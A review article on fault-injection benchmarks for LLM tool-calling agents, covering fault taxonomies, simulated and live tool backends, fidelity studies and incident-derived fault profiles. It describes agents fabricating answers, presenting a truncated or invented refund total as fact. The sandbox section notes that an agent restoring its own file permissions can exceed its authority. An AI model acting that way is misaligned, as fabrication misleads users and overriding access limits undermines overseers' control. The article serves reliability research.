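# Benchmarking LLM agents with injected tool faults: realism, control and what the results show

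## Tool faults and the reason for injecting them

In a fault-injection benchmark, researchers deliberately break an agent's tools and record what the agent does next. An agent here is a large language model (LLM) together with the software that connects it to its tools, which are outside programs such as a search engine, a database or a booking system. Most agent benchmarks measure how often an agent finishes a task while every tool works. In real use, tools time out, disappear, change their formats and occasionally return wrong data, so we can't tell from a high score on working tools how the agent will cope with these faults.

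### The agent loop and the Model Context Protocol

Iannillo's *ChaosLLM* describes the usual agent design as a loop. The software gives the model a task and a list of tools. The model writes a request naming a tool and its inputs. The software runs the tool and returns the output to the model, which writes either another request or a final answer. Each request, along with the resulting output or error, is one tool call.

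For example, a shop manager asks an agent for the total of last month's refunds. The agent uses an orders tool to search the shop's records for every refund from that month. It receives 200 rows, adds up the amounts and reports $9,400.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a vendor-neutral standard for this exchange. A client inside the agent's software connects to one or more servers that provide the tools. Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026), in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, treat the tool call as the key interface between client and server. The protocol standardizes the structure of that call but does not guarantee its content, so a reply can follow every formatting rule and still contain the wrong refund amounts. MCP is also convenient for researchers because an injector, the software layer that deliberately alters, delays or blocks tool calls, can sit between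 client and server. It can then work with any agent that uses MCP, without changes to the agent or its tools.

### Two ways to lose the refund total

If the orders tool times out, the agent receives an error message instead of rows. This is a loud fault, because the agent can tell from the message that something went wrong. If the tool instead returns 100 of the 200 rows, in the usual format and with nothing to mark the list as incomplete, the fault is quiet. The amounts in those 100 rows add up to $4,600. The terms follow Kraishan's *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026). Quiet faults are awkward because partial results remain available for later reasoning, as *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026), an audit of existing scientific tools, points out. After a timeout the agent has no amounts to add up, but it can total 100 rows as easily as 200.

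*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a failure as the event in which a service departs from correct service, and a fault as the cause of a failure. The failure of one component is an external fault for any component that depends on it. For example, an overloaded database is a fault inside the orders service. If the service then misses its deadline, it has failed, and that failure is a tool fault for the agent. If the agent goes on to give the manager a wrong total, the agent has failed too. For the agent, a tool fault is therefore a tool call that returns an error, returns late or never, or returns wrong or incomplete data.

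That definition excludes the agent's own mistakes, such as requesting the wrong month from a tool that works correctly, even though these also produce wrong totals. *RITE* (2026), a benchmark of quiet faults in e-commerce, likewise restricts the term "silent error" to an incorrect intermediate value, as opposed to bad planning or reasoning. Iannillo and colleagues also exclude attackers, and inject only ordinary production problems such as misconfiguration or a brief outage.

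Some tool faults do no damage to the task. Sun, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Tools Fail*, express this with a threshold:

d(o, o\*) > ε ⟹ s(ŷ | o) < s(ŷ | o\*)

Here o is the tool's output, o\* is the correct output, and d measures the distance between them. The score s rates the agent's final answer ŷ. When d exceeds the tolerance ε, the final answer gets worse. A misspelled customer name in the refund list stays within the tolerance because it doesn't change the total, but a hundred missing rows exceed it.

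Persistence, or how long a fault lasts, matters as much as its type. Iannillo and colleagues distinguish permanent faults, which recur on every call until someone repairs the cause, from transient faults, which soon pass without repair, and intermittent faults, which come and go in bursts. If the timeout is transient, the refund agent can retry the request and get its 200 rows. If it is permanent, every retry will fail, and the agent should look for another source or tell the manager that the figure is unavailable. Retrying can even mislead the agent, because a tool that always cuts the list at 100 rows will return the same 100 rows again, and the agent may well take the match for confirmation.

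### What the agent does about the fault

Detection means the agent treats the faulty result as a problem. It might remark that 100 refunds is low for a month, or ask the tool for a row count. Recovery means it reaches the correct outcome anyway, here by reporting $9,400. Fabrication means it asserts a wrong or unsupported answer as fact. The refund agent fabricates if it presents $4,600 as the month's total, or if it makes up a plausible figure after a timeout. An agent that says it could not retrieve the refunds has neither recovered nor fabricated, and under a permanent fault with no alternative source, that may be the best answer available.

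A mitigation is any change to the agent or its software that should reduce the harm. The simplest is a rule that repeats a call after an error. Another is a line in the instructions warning that tools can be wrong. A third is a monitor, which is separate software that checks results as they arrive. *Outcome Monitors* (2026) studies mitigations of this kind. The refund case suggests that no single mitigation will cover every fault. A rule that retries only after an error message will never act on the half list, because it comes without one.

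Sometimes a short program is enough to determine which of these things happened, for example by checking whether the agent's final figure is 9,400. For agents that change records, *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) uses code to inspect the final state of the system, such as whether a reservation is confirmed and has the right passenger's name. It is harder to write code that decides whether a sentence in the agent's transcript shows that it noticed a problem. For that, researchers often use an LLM judge, a language model that reads all or part of the run and grades it against written criteria.

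A language-model judge is cheap enough to grade thousands of runs, but it makes mistakes. Its verdict on the same run can also vary, so Iannillo and colleagues had theirs score every completed run five times and reported the median. Kraishan compared a judge with hand coding on 92 trials. They agreed in about 86% of trials on whether the agent had treated a result as a problem, but much less well on a finer three-way distinction.

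### Fault injection before agents

Fault injection comes from dependable computing, which studies whether people can justifiably rely on a computer system. Hsueh, Tsai and Iyer reviewed the method in *Fault Injection Techniques and Tools* in 1997, when engineers were already forcing voltages onto chip pins and flipping bits in memory. They explained that natural failures are hard to study because a crash destroys evidence, an error can stay hidden for a long time, and engineers can rarely recreate the circumstances of a failure in a large system. Waiting for natural failures is also slow, and field conditions vary so widely that the resulting statistics are open to doubt.

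The experimental setup they describe resembles a modern agent benchmark. It has a target system, a workload for the target to process, an injector that draws on a library of faults, and a monitor that records the effects. In an agent benchmark, the target is the agent, the workload is a set of tasks, and the library corresponds to the fault profile, which lists the faults the injector may use, with their proportions and persistence.

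Hsueh and colleagues also state that injecting faults does not yield measures such as the mean time between failures. The experimenter decides when the orders tool fails, so the experiment can show what the agent does after a timeout but not how often timeouts will occur.

*Assessing Dependability with Software Fault Injection* (Natella, Cotroneo and Madeira, 2016) surveys years of work on making injected faults representative of real ones while keeping the experiments efficient and the tools usable. Representative faults are hard to produce. *On Fault Representativeness of Software Fault Injection* reports more than 3.8 million experiments on three real systems with a state-of-the-art injection technique. Up to 72% of the injected faults did not represent the faults that remain in finished software, because the systems' regression tests consistently caught them.

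Internet companies took the idea further by injecting faults into systems that customers were using. Netflix ran a program called Chaos Monkey, which shut down randomly chosen virtual machines that hosted its live services, during working hours so that engineers could respond. Basiri, Behnam and colleagues (2017), in *Chaos Engineering*, turned this practice into an experimental procedure. Engineers choose a measure of normal service, which at Netflix was the number of viewers who start a video each second. They then make one component fail for a small group of users, leave it working for a control group, and look for a difference. In their example, if the service that records where a viewer stopped watching fails, viewers may have to start from the beginning, but the number of video starts should hardly change.

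They argue for running such experiments on the live system even where a full test copy is possible, because no copy reproduces everything. Simulated customers, for example, behave differently from real ones. *Maximizing Error Injection Realism for Chaos Engineering with System Calls* (2020) similarly considers it practically impossible to set up large systems realistically for testing. It is less clear how far others have followed this approach. *Let it be Chaos in the Plumbing!* (2025), a review of chaos engineering in software delivery, found surprisingly few sources that discuss experiments in production, although this is one of the method's founding principles.

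### What changes when the target is an agent

Conventional services handle a failed request with code that an engineer wrote beforehand, whereas an agent chooses each call based on the result of the last one. After a timeout, the refund agent may repeat the request, ask for one week at a time, try a payments tool or give up, and its choice may differ between runs of the same task. A fault can therefore change the whole course of a run, or have no effect if the agent never calls the broken tool.

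The other novelty is that agents state how they interpret a result. Kraishan observes that fault injection has traditionally measured recovery and ignored awareness, because conventional software has none. An agent has awareness in the limited sense that its output describes how it interprets the situation. If the refund agent writes that 100 rows seems too few and then fails to find the rest, the researcher knows that it noticed the problem but could not work around it. An agent that never noticed the problem ends with the same wrong total but needs a different repair. However, what an agent writes is imperfect evidence of what it noticed. Kraishan cites earlier work in which a model's written reasoning justified an answer without mentioning the cue that had produced it.

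In 2024 Sun and colleagues gave models simple arithmetic problems along with answers from a broken calculator, which had the wrong digit, magnitude or sign. The models tended to copy the wrong answers. These answers were already in the prompt, so the models had no further tool calls to choose. In 2025 Iannillo's ChaosLLM placed an injector between the model and its tools, and made the tools in five small tasks unreachable, slow, unresponsive or wrong. Each fault lasted for the whole run. Gupta also borrowed from chaos engineering, and added rate limits, truncated replies and changed data formats in four domains, including travel booking and customer support. Many benchmarks with more specialized aims appeared in 2026. For instance, Kraishan scores noticing, replanning and recovery separately, Iannillo and colleagues take their mix of faults from problem reports on public MCP projects, and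 *Outcome Monitors* copies faults from production incidents.

### Realism and controllability

All of these designs have to balance realism and control, a problem Hsueh and colleagues had already met in hardware. An engineer who attaches a probe to a chip's pins can choose when and where a fault occurs, but faults at the pins are not identical to those that arise inside the chip. Heavy-ion radiation mimics a natural cause of faults and reaches the inside of the chip, but nobody can set exactly when or where it will strike.

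Realism means that tools and faults behave as they do in service. For the refund agent, the orders tool would need to behave like a real one, including its page limits and the wording of its error messages. The injected faults would need to roughly match those of real order systems in kind, proportion and duration. Otherwise, researchers may end up measuring how well agents handle faults that seldom occur, which is the concern that the 72% figure raises for conventional software. Real faults also interact with their surroundings in ways a test designer may not think of. Basiri and colleagues describe a case at Netflix in which a service returned a transient error, a cache stored the error by mistake, and other clients that made the same request then received the stored error. An injector that fails one call and lets the next one through would miss this.

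Controllability means that the experimenter can fix the conditions of a test, repeat them, and vary one at a time. Researchers need it to identify what caused a difference in results. If one agent meets a timeout on its first call and another meets a partial list on its fifth, researchers can learn little from their scores about which agent handles faults better. Repetition is especially important because agents' results vary between runs even without faults. Kraishan found that two runs of the same task with no fault injected ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time. Researchers therefore cannot determine a fault's effect by comparing a single run with the fault to a single run without it.

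A simulated orders tool with 200 fixed rows is easy to control. The experimenter can remove the same 100 rows in every run and know that the right answer is always $9,400. But the simulation reproduces only the behaviour its author thought to include. A live service shows the full range of real behaviour, but its records change as customers return goods, so the right answer may change between runs. One compromise is to put an injector in front of a live service. This keeps the real replies and lets the experimenter choose when the fault occurs, but it cannot keep the shop's data fixed. It also leaves the risk of harm, which Basiri and colleagues say engineers must weigh against realism. Totalling refunds on a live system is safe enough to repeat, but if the task were to pay them, every run could move real money.

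## What answers the agent's tool calls

An injector changes only a few of the replies that an agent receives. The rest come from the backend, which is whatever runs the tools or imitates them. The backend matters most after a fault, because the agent can recover only through calls that the backend can answer. For example, if the refund agent gets 100 rows instead of 200, it might ask for a row count, try the payments tool or look for an exported file, and the backend has to answer whichever calls it makes. Researchers have used five kinds of backend: hand-written code, a language model, a sandbox, recorded replies and live services.

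### Hand-written simulations

The simplest backend is code that imitates a tool, like the simulated orders tool that always returns the same 200 refunds from a fixed table. Anyone can run it without an account, a network connection or a real shop.

For their benchmark ToolMaze, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Fail*, built 270 tools by hand, modelled on real APIs (application programming interfaces, through which one program requests data or actions from another). Each task has a rule specifying which tool should fail and the exact reply it should give. When a call matches the rule, the injector returns that reply, which may be a "not found" error or a well-formed answer with a wrong value. It passes every other call to the simulator. All models therefore receive the same faulty replies on a given task.

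Simulation also let Zhu and colleagues list every route to the right answer. They design each task as a graph of tool calls before it is worded as a request, group interchangeable tools, and list the valid orders. Their 100 simplest tasks have one valid path each, and their 100 most complex have six on average. With the full list, they can compare an agent's recovery with the shortest one possible. However, the list is complete only because the simulated world contains nothing else. In a real shop, an agent might find the refunds in an email attachment that the benchmark's designers hadn't considered.

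A fixed table also cannot reflect changes the agent makes. If the agent issues a refund and then asks for the month's total, it gets the old rows. The Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a general benchmark of tool use, avoids this by representing tools as Python objects that keep their contents between calls, so a file the agent creates in one call is still there in the next. τ-bench, which simulates customer service for an airline and a retailer, also lets the agent's calls change the underlying records.

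Stateful code can still differ from real services. In *MCP-Persona*, Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) caution that τ-bench's synthetic tools may deviate substantially from real systems. Their own benchmark covers personal applications such as Lark, a workplace suite with chat and calendars, where tests on people's actual accounts would be hard to repeat and would expose private data. To narrow the gap, they used test accounts to call the real servers with valid inputs and then with deliberately broken ones, such as wrong data types, missing fields, out-of-range values and contradictory combinations. A language model then read the recorded calls and replies and wrote Python programs to reproduce the servers' behaviour. The model finishes before any agent starts, so the tools are as repeatable as other code.

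### A language model in place of the tool

Writing code for thousands of tools takes a lot of work, so some researchers have a language model simulate the tools during the run. ToolEmu did this in 2023 to look for dangerous behaviour by agents without carrying out their actions. The model reads the tool's documentation and the agent's request, then writes a reply in the right format. If the agent asks for last month's refunds, the model makes up a plausible list. That list doesn't have to match any true total, and a second run may produce a different list, so the experimenter has no fixed figure to check the agent's answer against.

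One way to make such replies repeatable is to store them. Guo, Cheng and colleagues (2024) built *StableToolBench* from ToolBench, a large benchmark on public web APIs whose published scores they could no longer reproduce. When they tested its APIs, only 44.4% of calls succeeded. Their replacement server first looks for the agent's call in a cache of about 165,000 earlier replies. If the call is not there, the server tries the real API. If that fails, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo writes a reply from the documentation and up to five real examples. The server saves each new reply for the next agent that makes the same call.

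When Guo and colleagues reran older agents, the cache held about 97% of the agents' calls. For newer agents, it held 76% to 91%. When they switched off up to half of the working tools, agents' scores fell considerably without the new server but barely changed with it.

That stability complicates fault injection, because a backend that fills in for a dead API hides the fault the experimenter wants to study. An injector can still sit between the agent and such a server, but it must then intercept every later call to the broken tool. If it lets one through, the simulator will answer as though the tool had recovered.

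Guo and Cheng's team later replaced GPT-4 Turbo with MirrorAPI, a much smaller model trained for the job. *StableToolBench-MirrorAPI* (Guo, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes how they fine-tuned a model with 7 billion parameters on about 95,000 requests and replies from more than 7,400 APIs. Most of the replies are successes. The around 10,000 failed calls they kept all had a faulty request, for example one that lacked a required field. They removed calls that had failed because an API was temporarily down. Anyone can download the finished model and keep it unchanged, whereas a company may update a commercial model at any time.

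A backend that seldom fails can also change which agents look good. Some agents work straight through a task, while others use depth-first search, which lets them go back and try another branch when one fails. On the 2024 version of StableToolBench, this search raised the average score of ToolLLaMA, an open model trained to use tools, from 33.9% to 46.6%. With a version of MirrorAPI as the backend, the two scores were 22.8% and 22.9%. The evaluations used different language-model judges, so the lower overall scores mean little. Guo and colleagues suggest that the advantage of searching disappeared because fewer APIs failed during the runs, so agents had less need to backtrack. If they are right, tests on a reliable backend understate how much an agent gains from being able to recover from failures.

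### Sandboxes with real components

A sandbox is a closed-off part of a computer where an agent can use real software without affecting anything outside. For *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) built a sandbox called RetryRealistic, with eight tools. Four read, write, list and check real files. One runs shell commands, with 24 commands permitted and a 30-second limit. One queries a database in SQLite, a small database program that keeps its data in one file. One does arithmetic, and one sends web requests to a mock server on the same machine, which returns prepared answers.

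Before each run, the software builds a fresh directory with the task's files, permissions and database rows. A refund query, for example, would run on 200 real rows in a database. If the agent then asked for a row count, the count would match those rows because both come from the same table. If a language model simulated the tool instead, the count might not match. Each of the 30 tasks also deliberately includes an alternative route to the answer, and has a correct answer that code can check.

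Only three of the nine fault types come from the components themselves. For a permission fault, the software removes all access rights from the file before the run, so the operating system refuses to open it. For two web faults, the mock server returns a 503 code (service unavailable) or a 401 code (login required). For the other six, the injector alters a real output or writes the message that the real component would have sent. For example, an agent may read SQLite's "database is locked" error even though nothing has locked the database.

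Real components can let an agent repair a fault itself, as the permission fault shows. RetryRealistic normally blocks agents from changing file permissions. Kaynar and colleagues lifted that block for the 24 tasks in which this fault can occur, so that an agent could restore its own access with a standard command. They ran each task three times. The recovery rate of DeepSeek-V4, a reasoning model, rose from 9.7% (7 of 72 runs) to 81.9% (59 of 72). For Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, it rose only from 0 to 4.2%.

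The two models were less than 10 points apart with the block in place and almost 78 points apart without it. That difference cannot appear in a simulation that only returns the text "permission denied", because there are no real permissions for the agent to change. An author could write code to support this particular repair, but would have to anticipate it.

The repair may not always count as recovery. If a faulty script removed the access rights by accident, the manager would probably be glad if the agent restored them. But if an administrator closed the refund records on purpose, an agent that reopens them has exceeded its authority, and a scorer that checks only the final answer will still mark that answer correct.

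Even with real components, a sandbox is smaller and less active than a production system. Kaynar and colleagues list the restricted shell and the mock web server among their study's limitations. A single SQLite file in a fresh directory also lacks the other users and changing data that a shop's order service would have during the run.

### Recorded replies

Another approach is to call the real tools once and reuse their replies. *AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) does this for developers who want to test their own agents on an MCP server. The agent first does the task with its real tools, while AgentCheck stores each reply under the tool's name, the inputs and the call number. The agent then repeats the task with the stored replies, except at one chosen call, where the injector changes the reply. To test a mitigation, a developer can add it and run the agent a third time against the same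 fault.

In the refund example, the live orders tool returns 200 rows in the clean run. In the faulted run, the agent makes the same request and receives 100 of those rows from a stored copy. The rows keep their real format and amounts, and the developer can repeat the fault without changes in the underlying data affecting it.

Mazumder and Lia tested repeatability by rerunning 36 scenarios with the same stored replies, and got identical pass or fail results and recovery labels. They ran their agents at temperature 0, which reduces random variation by making a model pick its most likely next word. The scenarios came from a bundled set with fixed replies, so the result shows that the replay is stable but provides little evidence about runs in which the agent makes calls outside the recording.

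After a fault, an agent often makes calls that are not in the recording, because the recording covers only what the agent did when everything worked. An agent that notices the short list may ask for a row count, which it never requested in the clean run. According to Mazumder and Lia, later calls go to the live tool once the agent diverges, but the algorithm they print only looks up stored replies. A simple retry appears to raise the same problem. Each stored reply's label includes the call number, so a second request for the refunds has no stored reply if the agent asked only once in the clean run.

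Mixing stored and live replies can also create contradictions. Suppose the shop processes three more refunds after the clean run. The stored list has 200 rows, the faulted list the agent receives has 100, and the live tool now returns a count of 203. If the agent finds all 203 refunds and totals them correctly, the benchmark will still mark its answer wrong.

The clean run makes real calls with real consequences, so Mazumder and Lia intend live comparisons for servers that only read data or run in a sandbox. They leave it to the user to isolate destructive tools.

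### Live servers behind a proxy

An injector can also act as a proxy in front of live services, relaying messages and altering some of them. Iannillo and colleagues use such a proxy, MCP-Injector, with MCP-Bench, a set of tasks on live MCP servers. The agent gets real replies to every call that the proxy doesn't alter, so when it tries to recover from a fault, it faces the services' real limits and error messages.

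When live servers answer the tool calls, the experimenter can control the injected fault but little else. The servers may fail by themselves, even in clean runs where nothing is injected. The 44.4% success rate on ToolBench's APIs suggests how serious this can become. If a backend failed that often, agents would meet many faults in the clean runs, and the measured effect of the injected ones would shrink. ToolBench drew on a large public marketplace, so better-maintained servers may stay reliable for longer. Researchers can also alternate clean and faulted runs on the same day and log the natural errors, but anyone who repeats the experiment a year later will be working with different services.

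Each run against a live server also adds traffic to a service that other people use, and a task that writes data may change records they depend on.

### Whether simulated replies look right

Researchers have measured the fidelity of simulated tools in several ways, and a simulator can pass some of these tests while failing others. For StableToolBench, Guo and colleagues took 70 real APIs that still worked and showed three annotators a real and a simulated reply to the same call. The annotators chose which reply was more like a real one overall, which followed the documented format more closely, and which better answered the request. They often called it a tie, and otherwise they tended to find the simulated replies more lifelike than the real ones. In a separate check of 50 simulated replies, a human evaluator judged that 90% reasonably followed the documentation.

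The simulation may seem more realistic than the real service because GPT-4 Turbo works from the documentation, while real services often depart from theirs. While collecting data for MirrorAPI, the same team found so many poorly documented APIs that they filtered out replies that didn't match the documentation. This makes the training data cleaner, but it also removes some of the mismatches an agent would face in real use.

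Guo and colleagues argue that a simulator does not need to match the real answer. If a user asks about today's weather, any reasonable temperature will do. This is fair when testing whether an agent can choose a tool and call it properly. It is a problem for the refund total, where 200 plausible rows with invented amounts lead to the wrong figure. It is also a problem for quiet faults in general, because the experimenter must know the correct reply to corrupt it by a known amount.

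*EnvSimBench* checks correctness directly. For this test, Liu, Hui and colleagues (2026), in *EnvSimBench*, gave seven language models the current state of a system, a tool call and the tool's source code. Each model had to predict the reply and list the changes that the call would make to the system:

(ô, Δ̂) = f(s, a, c),  ŝ′ = Apply(s, Δ̂)

Here, s is the state before the call, a is the call and c is the code. The model f predicts a reply ô and a list of changes Δ̂. Applying those changes to s gives the predicted new state ŝ′. The researchers compared ô and ŝ′ with the reply and state they got by executing the code, and accepted only exact matches.

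The test has 400 calls from 167 environments. In 100 of them the state should stay the same, and every model got at least 99% of those states right. The other 300 calls change the state, and the models predicted the new state correctly only 10% to 23% of the time. Five of the seven models did much better on the replies to these 300 calls, matching between 64% and 82% of them word for word. The other two scored far lower because they tended to leave out the formatting around the message.

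A model playing a refund tool could therefore give the correct reply, "refund issued", without adding the refund to the shop's records. The agent would see nothing wrong. If it then asked for the month's total, it would get the old figure, a silent fault that nobody injected. In the test, when a call should have made three or more changes and the model got the state wrong, four of the models still gave a perfect reply 50% to 64% of the time.

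Exact matching is a harsh standard because one wrong field makes the whole state count as wrong. Some fields, such as the time of a transaction, depend on a clock that the model has no access to. Liu and colleagues also ran the main test with the models' extended reasoning switched off. In other respects, the test is easier than what simulators do in practice. The models were given the full state and the source code, and a mistake on one call did not carry over to the next. StableToolBench's simulator has only the documentation and a few examples.

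### Whether agents reach the same outcome

For a benchmark, the more useful test is to run the same agents on real and simulated tools and compare the results. Guo and colleagues did this for MirrorAPI. They had a model write new requests that each involved several APIs, ran two agents on them with the real services, and discarded any request that involved an unavailable tool, which left 158. They then ran three models, each with two search strategies, on the real APIs, on APIs simulated by GPT-4o, and on APIs simulated by MirrorAPI. They report that all the agents' scores with MirrorAPI were close to their scores with the real APIs, while scores with GPT-4o as the simulator were significantly lower.

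This suggests that convincing replies are not enough. Human annotators had accepted GPT-4 Turbo's imitations, but agents did noticeably worse when GPT-4o, a later model from the same company, simulated the tools. The two studies used different models and setups, so the contrast is only suggestive. Running both the human and agent comparisons on the same simulator would be worthwhile.

The agreement between MirrorAPI and the real APIs has limits. Language models graded the answers, and for one of the two scores they were told to judge whether an answer addressed every part of the request and to ignore factual accuracy unless there was a severe error. An agent that reported a made-up refund total could do well on that score in all three environments. Similar averages can also hide different results on individual requests. Most importantly, the researchers had removed requests with unavailable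 tools, so the comparison covers only working tools.

Some studies did examine error replies. MirrorAPI's test set includes 100 failed calls to APIs absent from the training data. On these, the similarity between simulated and real replies was 94.1 out of 100 for MirrorAPI and 36.0 for GPT-4o. On successful calls to unfamiliar APIs, the scores were much closer, at 69.9 and 63.1. A model not trained to simulate tools may therefore imitate successful replies reasonably well but error replies poorly.

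Wang and colleagues tested MCP-Persona's simulated tools on 50 recorded calls to 14 Lark tools, of which 25 had succeeded and 25 had failed. Before each test, they rebuilt the state the real server had been in, so that a missing user or calendar could not cause a false mismatch. The simulated tools accepted 23 of the 25 successful calls and rejected 24 of the 25 failed ones, for an accuracy of 94%. Tools written from the documentation alone reached 58%, wrongly rejecting 13 of the successful calls and accepting 8 of the failed ones.

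Tools based only on documentation also gave generic error messages, while the real server sends specific codes. An agent may need those codes to decide whether to retry, correct its request or give up. This is good evidence for the method, but it covers only one application and compares the tools' replies, not what agents do next.

EnvSimBench has only 20 failed calls. All seven models correctly left the state unchanged every time, and six of them matched 80% to 95% of the error replies exactly. Claude Sonnet 4.6 matched only 15%, because it returned the error message without the structure around it. An agent could probably use the bare message, but software that looks for a status field might not be able to.

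The errors that MirrorAPI and MCP-Persona reproduce mostly come from incorrect requests. Timeouts, outages, rate limits and truncated lists have a different cause, and none of these fidelity studies tests them as a group. Guo and colleagues say that MirrorAPI does not address connection failures, and suggest that users add them by changing the simulator's instructions or by introducing failures manually. An injector can introduce failures manually by supplying the error text, but then its author has to get the text right.

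Whoever writes the simulator also has to decide whether a failed call took effect. If a call to pay a refund times out, a real service may have sent the money before the connection dropped. A simulator that treats every timeout as a call that never ran will make a retry look safer than it is.

### Comparing the backends

Each backend involves a different trade-off. In the table, "side effects" means the changes the agent's calls make to data, and "risk to outsiders" means possible harm to people or services outside the experiment.

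| Backend | Repeatability | Error fidelity | Side effects | Cost | Risk to outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written simulation | High | Limited to errors the author included; better if the code comes from recorded calls | Only those the author programmed | Work on every tool; cheap to run | None during runs |
| Language model as the tool | Low, unless a cache stores the replies | Fair for rejected requests after training; untested for outages | Unreliable, even when the reply is correct | Little work per tool; a model call for each new reply | None, unless some calls go to real APIs |
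| Sandbox with real components | High | Real for some faults; written by the injector for others | Real, inside the sandbox | Setup for every task; cheap to run | Very low |
| Recorded replies, then live calls | High until the agent diverges | Real replies, with one altered by the injector | None in replay; real in the clean run and after divergence | At least one live run per task | Low for reading; real for writing |
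| Live servers behind a proxy | Low; only the injected fault is fixed | Real natural errors; injected ones depend on the injector | Real | Accounts, fees and upkeep | Highest |

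## Which faults are injected, and in what proportions

Experimenters have to choose a fault profile (which faults to inject, and in what proportions), and the choice can change scores a great deal. For example, a refund agent that repeats every failed call will look reliable if most of the faults in its orders tool are brief timeouts, but unreliable if most are expired logins. Researchers have built fault profiles by giving every call the same chance of failing, choosing a list of fault types by hand, or counting the faults that people report in real tools.

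### One failure probability for every call

Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) tried the simplest profile in *AgentCE-Bench*, rejecting each tool call at random with a fixed probability. Agents in this benchmark fill the gaps in a timetable or similar grid while respecting limits on cost, workload and so on. The fault experiment tested one model, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, on course timetables only. The model's scores fell noticeably when the probability rose from 0 to 0.1, and fell further at 0.3.

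A single failure probability is easy to report, repeat and raise in steps. But if each call fails independently, a few retries get past nearly every fault. At p = 0.1, the chance that a call and two retries all fail is 0.1³, or one in a thousand, and even at p = 0.3 it is under 3%. A profile like this therefore contains only loud, transient faults. Real failures often come in clusters, because the overloaded database that caused one timeout may well still be overloaded a second later.

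Yang and colleagues intend the rejections to mimic network timeouts and service errors, but they give no source for the rates of 10% and 30%. Their model took about 156 steps per task in the main experiment. If each step makes one call, a 10% rate means around 16 rejections in an average task.

### Fault types chosen by hand

A longer list of faults can include silent and persistent ones. In ReliabilityBench, Gupta labels the middle setting λ = 0.2, although the configuration makes 17.5% of calls fail. When a call fails, the injector picks one of five faults: a timeout (25% of the time), a temporary rate limit (25%), a partial reply (20%), a changed data format (15%) or stale data (15%). Each call therefore has a 4.4% chance of a timeout (0.175 × 0.25). Gupta gives each fault a plausible cause, such as a latency spike for the timeout, but no data to support the percentages.

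The lighter and heavier settings differ in the kinds of fault as well as the rate. At λ = 0.1, 7.5% of calls fail, through timeouts, slow replies or empty replies. At λ = 0.3, 27.5% fail, and the faults also include lasting rate limits and failures that spread from one tool to another. If an agent scored worse at 0.3 than at 0.1, nobody could tell whether more faults or harsher faults were responsible. Gupta's published experiments avoid this problem because they use only λ = 0 and λ = 0.2.

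The proportions can determine the headline score. Sigdel and Baral (2026), in *ToolMisuseBench*, chose five families of faults: timeouts, rate limits, authorization failures, schema drift (an unannounced change in the inputs a tool expects) and misleading rewrites of error messages. They tested three simple baseline agents on 1,000 tasks, and all three had an overall success rate of 0.25. The overall rate is a weighted average:

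S = Σ w_f · s_f

Here w_f is the share of tasks with fault f, and s_f is the agent's success rate on those tasks. Each baseline succeeded on about half of the tasks with timeouts or schema drift, and on none of those with authorization failures or rate limits. Since each fault has an equal share of the tasks, the overall success rate is about 0.25. If Sigdel and Baral had left out authorization failures and rate limits, the same agents would have scored about 0.5.

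Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentNoiseBench*, started from records of real use. They examined logs of users working with agents and looked for problems that were both common and costly. Their five types of tool noise are execution failures, incomplete replies, wrong replies, misleading content and redundant information. The last of these is not always a tool fault as defined here, since a reply can be long-winded and still be correct and complete. They then had a language model generate the noise, and searched for the instructions that made it most harmful:

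θ\* = arg max L(A, G(x; θ)), provided that G(x; θ) is still solvable

In this formula, x is the original task, G is the model that adds noise, and θ is its instructions. L measures how much the noise lowers the performance of a fixed reference agent A. After the search, Wang and colleagues used the same instructions θ\* for every agent they tested. The types of fault come from real logs, but the individual faults are especially hard for a strong agent. The average accuracy drop of 20.8% in AgentNoiseBench, which covers both tool noise and badly worded user requests, is therefore best read as a result for difficult conditions rather than typical ones.

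Benchmarks commonly require that tasks stay solvable. *Beyond Function Calling* (2026), which introduces the ToolBench-X benchmark, likewise places recoverable hazards in tasks that agents could otherwise complete. Researchers can then attribute a failed run to the agent. However, such tasks never test whether an agent stops when it should, for example by telling the shop manager that the refund total is unavailable.

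ToolMaze, by Zhu and colleagues, arranges faults in a grid instead of a list. Each fault is either explicit (loud) or implicit (quiet), and either transient or permanent. Every task runs once without a fault and once under each of the four combinations. This makes the combinations easy to compare, but it also gives a quiet transient fault the same weight as a loud permanent one. Equal weights are a sensible default for a controlled comparison, though there is no reason to expect the four kinds of fault to be equally common in a real order system.

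### Proportions from incident reports

Iannillo and colleagues tried to replace such choices with data. In September 2025, they collected 1,774 active public code repositories of MCP servers from two online registries. From each repository, they downloaded up to 200 recent issues (mostly problem reports and requests) and pull requests (proposed code changes). They combined each with its comments, which produced 103,166 threads. They then filtered the threads by keyword and removed duplicates, build problems and non-English text, which left 57,240. OpenAI's GPT-4o classified each remaining thread by failure mode and persistence.

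Most of the threads (42,411) did not describe a failure. Another 261 had no clear failure mode, and 744 had a clear mode but no clear persistence. That left 13,824 usable failures in six modes. An explicit error replaces the result with an error message. An incorrect output has the right format but the wrong content, and a minor mistake is a small error of the same kind. An invalid output breaks the format, for example by giving text where a number belongs. A delayed response arrives late. In a silent drop, no response arrives, so despite its name it is not a quiet fault in the sense used here, where the agent receives a normal-looking result.

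| Failure mode | Permanent | Intermittent | Transient | Share of usable failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit error | 9,075 | 669 | 97 | 71.2% |
| Incorrect output | 1,733 | 155 | 1 | 13.7% |
| Silent drop | 963 | 167 | 4 | 8.2% |
| Invalid output | 511 | 47 | 1 | 4.0% |
| Delayed response | 157 | 51 | 1 | 1.5% |
| Minor mistake | 177 | 15 | 0 | 1.4% |

Each of the 18 combinations gets a weight equal to its count divided by 13,824. Permanent explicit errors have a weight of 9,075/13,824, or 65.6%, so the injector should pick them in about two of every three draws. Permanent faults of all modes make up 91.3% of the total weight, intermittent faults 8.0% and transient faults 0.75%.

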